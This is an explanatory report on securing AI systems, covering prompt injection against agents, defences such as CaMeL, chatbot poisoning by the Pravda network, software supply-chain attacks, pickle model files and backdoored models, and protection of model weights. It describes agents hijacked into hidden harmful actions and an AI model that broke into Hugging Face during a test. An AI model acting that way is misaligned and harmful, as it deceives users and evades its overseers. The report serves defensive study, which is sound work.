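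A drone can check its satellite position against inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. If it has flown east at 30 metres a second for a minute, it should be 1,800 metres from its starting point. If the satellite signal puts it at 1,400 metres, the 400-metre gap exceeds a tolerance of, say, 100 metres and raises an alarm. A spoofer can delay the alarm by shifting the position only a metre a second. Inertial errors also build up over time, so the tolerance has to grow on long flights. Many navigation systems use the satellite position to correct the inertial estimate, so a slow false shift can corrupt both.

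Cross-checking is just as useful for recognition, but the rule for combining sensors matters. Suppose a drone has an ordinary camera and a heat camera, each with a model that detects 90% of tanks and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for tanks. If their errors are independent:

| Rule | Tanks detected | Other vehicles mistaken for tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras must agree | 81% | 0.25% |
| Either camera is enough | 99% | 9.75% |

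If a system identifies a tank only when its ordinary and thermal cameras agree, decoys are harder to build, because a canvas tank must also be warm. But real tanks are easier to hide, because the enemy has to fool only one camera. Errors are also rarely independent, since fog affects both cameras and models trained on similar pictures may share the same weaknesses.

Signing data lets a receiver check that a message came from its supposed sender. The sender computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver can check the code without knowing the key. The hashes used to check training files don't prove who sent them, because anyone can compute a hash. Europe's Galileo satellites now include authentication codes in their open signals, and military satellite signals are encrypted. Both measures make signals much harder to imitate, but an attacker can still record a genuine signal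 and rebroadcast it. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured distance, and the code is still valid because the message hasn't changed.

### Instructions hidden in text

Databases once had a similar problem. A visitor to a website could type a database command into a field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Developers largely solved this by sending the site's command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this doesn't work for language models because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Training can make the model favour some parts of the sequence,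 but nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

One example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. If the model can only produce a score, the damage is limited to a wrong score, but if it can also send email or release payments, the applicant may be able to use those tools through it.

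Users may not notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to take over agents running on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply. In one, an agent asked to find urgent emails marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Greater capability was only weakly associated with greater resistance.

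Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single message, because contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to trigger. But the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

Attacks on the open web appear to be much less sophisticated. Google searched for known types of injected instructions in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Most of the instructions it found came from individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, according to the findings quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Common Crawl doesn't include private email, pages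 behind a login or most social media, so the search would miss an attack aimed at a particular bank or ministry.

### Training and filtering against injected instructions

Developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and the newest models are much better at it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported results from a test in which the security firm Gray Swan allowed attackers up to 15 attempts. The attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic was reporting on its own product, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

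A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts reportedly succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. Attempts apparently always fail in some situations and succeed easily in others, so the average success rate is a poor guide to the risk in any particular use.

Safeguards outside the model, such as filters, also help. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that they cut the success rate of attacks on a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. But repeated attempts can still get through. VentureBeat reports that attackers had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

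Many published defences have faced only a fixed list of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them against an automated attacker that revised its text after learning whether earlier attempts had worked. The attacker needed no access to the model or knowledge of the defence. On the small model GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every attack from the fixed list but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so it completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

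Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. When the user told an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent to do whatever a document said, even the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests. A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction, but an attacker can add an item to a to-do list that the user has asked the agent to complete.

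### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from an office supplier. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the invoice and returns the two numbers. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the organisation's rules before each use of a tool.

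An instruction hidden in the invoice to email the customer list now has no effect, because the model that plans the steps never reads it. A hidden instruction could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong account number. Preventing that requires a rule, such as paying only accounts the company already has on file.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the separation without any such rules. The study used five models in systems where a coordinating agent assigns work to specialised agents, and ran 949 attack cases per model in each set-up. CaMeL cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Almost all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general resistance.

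The remaining successful attacks all happened when one agent passed work to another. In a separate demonstration, the coordinating agent retrieved a summary of job applicants from a database and told a messaging agent to send it to a colleague. The summary contained an injected instruction, which the messaging agent trusted because it arrived as part of the coordinator's request, so it emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. No attack then succeeded in 949 cases, though the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

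CaMeL makes agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The fix for handovers lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Agents do worse because the privileged model has to plan every step before the data is read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. These results contradict that, at least for groups of agents. Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, and that it reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. Two other defences that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced usefulness by at most 7 points, and adaptive attacks on them succeeded at most 11% of the time for any kind of request.

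*INFUSE* (2026) reports much worse results for agents that type commands to a computer's operating system. Neither a CaMeL-style control nor Progent clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut useful work by 64 to 75% on three of four models. These results apply only to the versions adapted for the tests, but they suggest that defenses that work for agents with a short list of tools may not work for agents with a command line, because that one tool can do almost anything.

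A simpler defence is to narrow the model's permissions. David C recommends a rule, proposed by the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A bank's agent reading a customer's message could then show that customer's balance but couldn't release a payment that the bank had held. The rule limits the damage even if the injection succeeds, but it also prevents some of the most attractive uses of agents, such as an assistant that reads a stranger's email and acts on it without asking. David C suggests that an organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

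### False text and the Pravda network

Separation prevents the system from following instructions in a document, but the quarantined model can still rely on the document's false claims. Many chatbots search the web, add the pages they find to the prompt, and base their answers on them. A chatbot can therefore repeat a false claim from an article as soon as its search finds the page, without any training on the article.

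The best-known example is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that publishes pro-Kremlin material. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concludes that its target was chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard, the misinformation-tracking company where Sadeghi and Blachez work, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and 33% of the answers repeated them. Another 48.2% identified the claims as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

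Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On one day in April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from both Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim, though about a third of the others presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports".

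Much of the difference comes from the questions. Three of the 13 concerned false claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of the answers to these cited Pravda. Fourteen of the citations came from NewsGuard's very specific questions, and the other twenty from questions that Alyukov and colleagues wrote to match obscure Pravda stories. They attribute the citations mainly to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. The last criticism seems inconsistent with the breakdown in The Decoder, which lists debunking separately.

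Alyukov and colleagues make a good case that an ordinary user would rarely see these claims. Their case against deliberate manipulation is weaker. They reason that if the network had successfully manipulated the chatbots, its sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. But a propagandist is most likely to succeed on subjects nobody else has written about, and 3.6 million articles can cover many of them. They acknowledge that someone can create such a data void on purpose. Their 13 questions in English cannot rule out either explanation.

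Pravda's claims can also reach a chatbot through sources that people trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors steadily citing Pravda sites. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) notes that analysts and AI systems both rely on sources such as Wikipedia. An intelligence analyst who checks a chatbot's answer against Wikipedia may therefore find the same false claim and take it as confirmation.

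Signatures don't help much here because they show who published an article, not whether it is true. Pravda could sign all of its own articles. A developer could restrict searches to approved publishers, but the chatbot would then have less information about the subjects that reputable media don't cover.

Confirmation through a second channel works better for a claim that matters. If an email asks the bank to send a supplier's payments to a new account, the bank should call the number it already has on file, not the one in the email. An army that reads online about a troop movement can send a drone to look, but finding the same report on 150 websites adds no confirmation if one network runs them all. An agent's account of what it did isn't a second channel, because the attacks in the competition did not show in the final reply. Any request for approval should come from separate software that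 displays the actual payment. These checks take minutes or hours, so they suit a change of bank account or a decision to strike better than the thousands of routine questions people ask chatbots.

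## Compromised software, model files and shared platforms

Attackers can poison training data or supply false inputs without changing an AI system's software. Changing the software gives them more options, and doesn't always require breaking into the organisation that runs it. Most organisations build AI systems largely from parts that others publish, so an attacker can tamper with one of those parts and wait for someone to install it.

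### How an organisation assembles an AI application

Suppose the bank builds the assistant that reads customers' messages. Its developers write a small program and get almost everything else from outside. They may ask for ten code packages and receive a hundred, because each package depends on others that the installer fetches automatically. They download a model instead of training one, and a serving program loads its weights into memory and passes requests to it. Connected tools let the model look up an account or send a reply. An automated build pipeline fetches all the parts, tests them and installs the result on the bank's servers.

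| Part | Usual source | What a tampered version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Code packages | Public registries, such as PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript | Run as soon as the bank installs or starts them, and copy passwords and keys |
| Model file | Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models | Run code when the bank loads it, or carry a backdoor in its weights |
| Serving program | A package or a ready-made software bundle (a container image) | Read every message and change every reply |
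| Connected tools | Suppliers and public collections | Misuse the agent's access to accounts and email |
| Build pipeline | The bank's own set-up, with outside tools inside it | Add code to everything the bank builds |

The build pipeline is especially attractive to attackers because it usually holds the passwords, keys and access tokens needed to publish software and change live systems.

### Model files that run code

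A file of model weights needs to contain little more than numbers, but many also contain instructions, usually because they were saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when a program loads the file. Most steps create something harmless, such as a number or a list, but others import a named function from the software on the computer and call it. A model with an unusual structure may need such calls, but an attacker can name the function that sends commands to the operating system, and the attacker's command then runs while the file is loading. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on the user's machine.

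Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this danger by storing only the weight values, which a program can copy into memory. The format cannot encode a function call. The code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else, usually a package that the user still has to trust. Safetensors also doesn't protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weight values.

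Pickle files are still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure covers only new repositories, so it doesn't show that use of older pickle files has fallen as far. One of the newer pickle files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

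A restricted loader makes pickle safer by allowing only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main toolkit for building models, has used one by default since November 2024. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that this loader would block. Some software libraries switch the loader off so that their models will work. Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, that creates a separate list for each library by analysing its source code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests, but also about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

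Another approach is to scan the file before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, including all 21 that the platform had labelled "unsafe". Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every example of an attack that reached a dangerous function indirectly. Qin and colleagues propose a scanner called DITTO, which traces what the file would do without running it and checks whether each function call is consistent with rebuilding a model. It detected all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. However, they assembled the test set themselves, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt to the scanner.

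### Attacks through trusted packages

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets one program use language models from many companies. The March 2026 attack on it began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build pipeline. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers stole a privileged access token from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some that the attackers could still use. On 19 March the attackers published a tampered version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of its build-pipeline add-on to malicious code. This code copied credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Trivy's team contained the attack in about three hours, but the attackers regained access three days later.

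On 24 March, attackers uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the intrusion to Trivy, though the investigation was still open at the time. The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to the attackers. Schneier's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) points out that in one version, the malware ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

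According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first warning from a user came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the removal came at 2 hours 32 minutes. In that time, the package was downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM reports an exposure of only about 40 minutes, and Willison (2026) cites an outside count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI runs the registry, so its figures are probably the best available, but they don't show how many victims there were. One build pipeline may download a package many times a day, while an organisation's internal copy can serve hundreds of machines after a single download. Corgea (2026), a security company, repeats another source's estimate of about 434,000 exposed pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations. That number of pipelines is nearly four times PyPI's download count.

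In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of web-development tools, within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). A worm, or self-spreading program, carried the attack to more than 170 packages, including some that the French model developer Mistral publishes so programmers can connect their software to its models. Mistral (2026) traced the compromise to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. Its tampered JavaScript packages didn't work because of a mistake in the malicious code, but its Python package stole credentials. The tampered Mistral packages were each online for about three hours.

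Attackers can also get in through an AI agent. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its public code page. The agent could run commands, and *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that a prompt injection in a report's title could eventually expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. A security researcher warned the company on 1 January 2026, but it took no action until he went public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February somebody used the still-active token to publish a version of Cline that installed another program, OpenClaw, without permission. The version stayed up for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate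 program, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute software that steals credentials.

These attacks were discovered within hours, which may make such attacks seem easier to catch than they are. The LiteLLM malware had a bug that kept starting new processes until the machine crashed, and Trend Micro believes nobody would have noticed the malware otherwise. A quieter attack might still be undiscovered and therefore missing from incident reports.

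Shared platforms are also valuable targets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with public models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that the intruder was an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test and that no human directed the attack.

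### Inventories of components

After the LiteLLM attack, organisations had to find out whether they had installed either of the two tampered versions. Some had never chosen LiteLLM themselves but used packages that depend on it. Willison cites a count of 2,337 such packages, 88% of which would have allowed a tampered version to be installed.

An inventory of components, often called a bill of materials, makes this search much faster. For AI systems, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends recording each model's architecture, training data sources, fine-tuning history, software dependencies and later changes. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds configuration to the inventory, because attackers can exploit some flaws only under certain settings. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*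 (2026) extends the idea to skills, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities.

An inventory doesn't block attacks, and its accuracy depends on the information available. If the model's developer doesn't disclose the training data, the bank can't list it. Even known problems may be hard to fix. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examined security problems that developers had reported in AI projects and found very few practical solutions for those involving models and data. The bank can replace a faulty package in minutes, but replacing a faulty model may mean testing the whole assistant again.

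### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a model or dataset by signing the file's hash with a secret key. A valid signature shows that someone with that key signed this exact file. Checking it will detect a file that an attacker swapped on a download site, even if only one weight is different. The check can't show whether the signer was honest, whether the key was stolen, or whether the file was safe when it was signed.

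The malicious TanStack packages passed this kind of check because they carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of the source code and build process that produced a package. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for attestations, explains that the attackers ran their code inside TanStack's release process and signed with its legitimate credentials. The attestations so produced correctly named TanStack's code repository and release process, and looked the same as those on genuine packages.

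The SLSA project argues that a build system meeting its Level 3 standard would have prevented this attack, because it isolates builds from one another and from the signing keys. The provenance system built into npm meets only Level 2. SLSA is defending its own standard, but it also admits that Level 3 doesn't detect malicious source code. As a simpler measure, it suggests an alarm for packages published by failed release runs. Both of the runs that published the malicious packages ended with the status "failure", so this alarm would have exposed the attack within minutes.

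### A signed model with a backdoor

Signatures help even less if the attack happened before the model existed. Suppose an honest developer trains a model on web text that includes enough poisoned documents to create a backdoor. When a message contains a certain phrase, the model treats the sender as a verified customer. The bank then downloads the model to use in its assistant.

1. The developer computes a hash of every training file and signs the list. The poisoned documents are already in the files, so the hashes cover them too.
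2. The developer trains the model, saves it in Safetensors format and signs the file.
3. The bank downloads the model and recomputes its hash, which matches. The signature is valid.
4. The bank checks the signed list of training files against its inventory and finds the right dataset in the right version. A malware scan finds nothing, because the file contains only weights.
5. The bank tests the assistant on several thousand ordinary messages. None contains the phrase, and the results are good.
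6. The assistant goes into use. A fraudster sends the phrase and asks it to release a held payment, and it does.

Every check worked correctly. The bank has exactly the file that the developer made, and the hashes match because both sides computed them from the same poisoned model.

Retraining the model would not expose the backdoor either. With ordinary software, an independent party can sometimes rebuild a package from the same source code and compare the result with the original, as SLSA recommends. But two training runs can produce different weights even without tampering, so a difference does not prove tampering, and a second model trained on the same data would probably have the same backdoor. Either the developer has to find the poisoned data before signing the model, or the bank has to find the backdoor by examining the model's behaviour or weights.

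If someone later discovers the poisoned documents, the bank can use the signed records to find out whether its model was trained on the version of the dataset that contained them. The developer can use the same records to identify every other model that was.

### Isolation, delayed updates and keys

The bank can limit what malware in a package can steal by running its serving program on a machine that holds no unnecessary credentials and can contact only a few approved addresses. The LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's own, and such a machine would have blocked the transfer. The bank can also open unfamiliar pickle files on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing. But a program like LiteLLM needs the keys to the model services it connects to, so isolation can't protect those keys from malware inside the program.

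Delaying updates gives other people time to find an attack. PyPI suggests refusing package versions less than, for example, three days old. That would have avoided the tampered versions of LiteLLM, Cline and Mistral's packages, which were all gone within about eight hours. Developers can also use a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, so that a new release isn't installed unnoticed. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed package versions and was unaffected by the attack. Many users had no such protection. People and programs install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in the 2 hours 32 minutes the attack lasted. The 119,000 downloads of tampered versions were about 46% of that total.

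A delay would not have helped users of Trivy's build-pipeline add-on, because its old version labels began pointing to new code. Aqua Security advises them to specify the code by its hash instead of its label. Three days may also be too short. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded certain Trivy images from Docker's platform over three days and seven hours. Somebody also still has to find the malware if everyone waits. PyPI relies partly on researchers who scan new packages, but FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) credits FutureSearch itself, an outside user, with first reporting the LiteLLM attack.

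Delays also postpone security fixes. Once a flaw in an installed package becomes public, attackers can exploit it until the bank updates, so a three-day delay gives them three more days. PyPI therefore recommends pairing delays with a scan for known vulnerabilities. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security fixes. The bank would then install an urgent fix the same day and let routine updates wait.

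Good key management limits what an attacker can do with stolen credentials, which may give access to anything from a package registry to the storage that holds a developer's model weights. Aqua Security and Cline both replaced their credentials after learning of a problem, but both left a working one behind. Cline had checked a management page that showed no active tokens. It now tests whether the old credential still works.

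PyPI recommends replacing long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly. Somebody used Cline's token eight days after the company tried to cancel it, by which time a short-lived token would have expired. But the TanStack attackers stole a short-lived token from a running build and used it at once. Short expiry times therefore work best with isolated builds, where malicious code can't reach the token.

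## Theft and copying of models

Malware like that in the LiteLLM attack might steal the key to an AI developer's stored weights, and the attacker could then take the model instead of tampering with it. Most leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights secret and sells only access. A rival who wants a closed model's abilities can steal the weights, or pay for a large number of answers and train another model on them.

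### Ways to reach the weights

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups.

| Group | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits a software flaw, either a known one that the company hasn't fixed or one that its maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Guesses a password, finds an exposed one or tricks an employee into revealing it |
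| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the login or encryption system itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a wrong setting or a less protected second copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or reconstructs or imitates the model from its outputs |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Taps a line, picks up signals that equipment gives off, or gets into a network with no outside connection |
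| Physical access | 7 | Plants a device, enters the building or, at the extreme, takes it over with soldiers |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier's software, equipment or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or blackmails an employee, or gets an agent hired |

Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real systems, though mostly not to steal AI models. They usually have to combine several in sequence. The breach of the password-manager company LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had existed for more than two years. At an AI laboratory, an attacker might take over a researcher's laptop in the same way, wait for the researcher to log in, and copy the model weights using the researcher's access rights.

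Strong defenses against one group of attacks don't make up for weak defenses against another. A perfect login system doesn't protect the weights if somebody left a second copy on a test server. Some attack tools are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into.

RAND's experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for criminal groups and other attackers up to OC3 but feasible for states. The ratings assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic protection, so they don't show how likely a theft from a well-guarded laboratory would be. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers and bribery.

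Few public cases exist to check these opinions against. By 2024 RAND had counted one leak, "and arguably two", of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites a language model from Meta that appeared online in 2023 and one from Mistral that appeared in early 2024. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks provide little evidence of how hard it is to break into a developer's own storage.

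### Five levels of protection

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Login with a second factor, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers (OC2) | Weights only on servers, with every copy monitored; security tests by outsiders |
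| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval of sensitive actions by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; severe limits on suppliers |

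At SL2, a researcher with the right permissions may still be able to open the file of weights and copy it. At SL3, the researcher instead sends a request, such as to run the model on a text, and receives the result. The software has no command that returns the weights, so to copy them, a dishonest researcher or an intruder using the researcher's account would first have to find a flaw in the software.

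SL4 includes confidential computing, which encrypts the weights even while they are in use. Only a protected part of the hardware decrypts them, so someone who controls the server can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers leave a 1% chance and four leave 0.01%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, which they are not if one administrator can switch them all off.

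The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, but others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

### Where the laboratories stand

Laboratories don't publish their security levels, so outsiders can only estimate them. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group preparing defences against the most capable states. In a talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she said she thought most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the leading companies as broadly at SL3. The difference matters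 because SL2 doesn't cover threats from insiders. On either estimate, the laboratories could not reliably keep out a state that made stealing their weights a priority.

Thiergart talks to the companies regularly, but she offered no measurements, and she has a reason to stress the gap because her group exists to close it. The companies' own commitments also suggest a gap. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, notes that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI's framework committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models. He explains this partly by incentives. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security when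 its competitors don't may fall behind them.

Few people who have written about SL5 expect it soon. *Implications of the AI security gap* estimates that even a minimal version is at least several years away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5.

### A draft standard for SL5

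The Task Force published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The standard concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff that a laboratory has to plan years ahead. The goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. The June update contains 43 controls in ten families. Most of these controls add instructions to security controls that the US government already uses.

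The design has two zones. The outer one is a network with no connection to the internet, where researchers work and AI agents run experiments. It contains "weight enclaves", the only places where computers can read the weights of a protected model. Only tested and signed programs may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Each enclave must fit in one facility, in rooms built to stop radio signals from leaking out. Two people must always be present, and anyone who enters without an escort must pass the strictest staff vetting.

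Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. The chips should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them, but Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on that computer's processor. Commercial designs also aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so the Task Force wants laboratories to approach chip makers now.

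The draft leaves other problems open. Data from outside could contain poisoned examples or injected instructions, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker. They also don't know whether encrypted connections between distant data centres can withstand an attack by a top state. If they can't, laboratories may have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives. A training run spread over several sites might then exchange updates only once a day, and they say training this way may not work at all.

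Their main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a laboratory could accept isolation more easily than a company that depends on millions of customers' requests, which can't disconnect its model from the internet. Nevo proposes building small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them, then full-scale government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

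### Limits on outgoing data

The standard also caps how much data can physically leave an enclave. A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a low-bandwidth connection can carry the answers but would take a long time to carry the weights.

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out at 1 gigabit a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. With a cap of 100 gigabytes (GB) a day on outgoing data, it takes ten days. The table assumes that a token of text takes up about four bytes.

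| Outgoing limit | Time to take 1 TB | Text that could leave each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 2.7 trillion tokens |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | 25 billion tokens |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 2.5 billion tokens |
| 1 GB a day | 2.7 years | 250 million tokens |

The thief also has to share the cap with legitimate traffic. If the laboratory normally uses 90 GB of its daily 100 GB, the thief can take only 10 GB a day without delaying anyone's work, so the theft takes 100 days. Defenders then have more than three months to notice that the connection is always full. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into the hardware, where it holds even if nobody detects the theft, because an intruder with administrator rights might switch off a software limit.

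A thief can cut the time from ten days to five by storing each weight in half a byte, which usually reduces the model's ability only a little. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own cap, a thief with access to all of them can take a tenth of the model from each and finish in one day. A drive that holds the whole terabyte fits in a pocket, so the cap is useless without guards and searches at the door.

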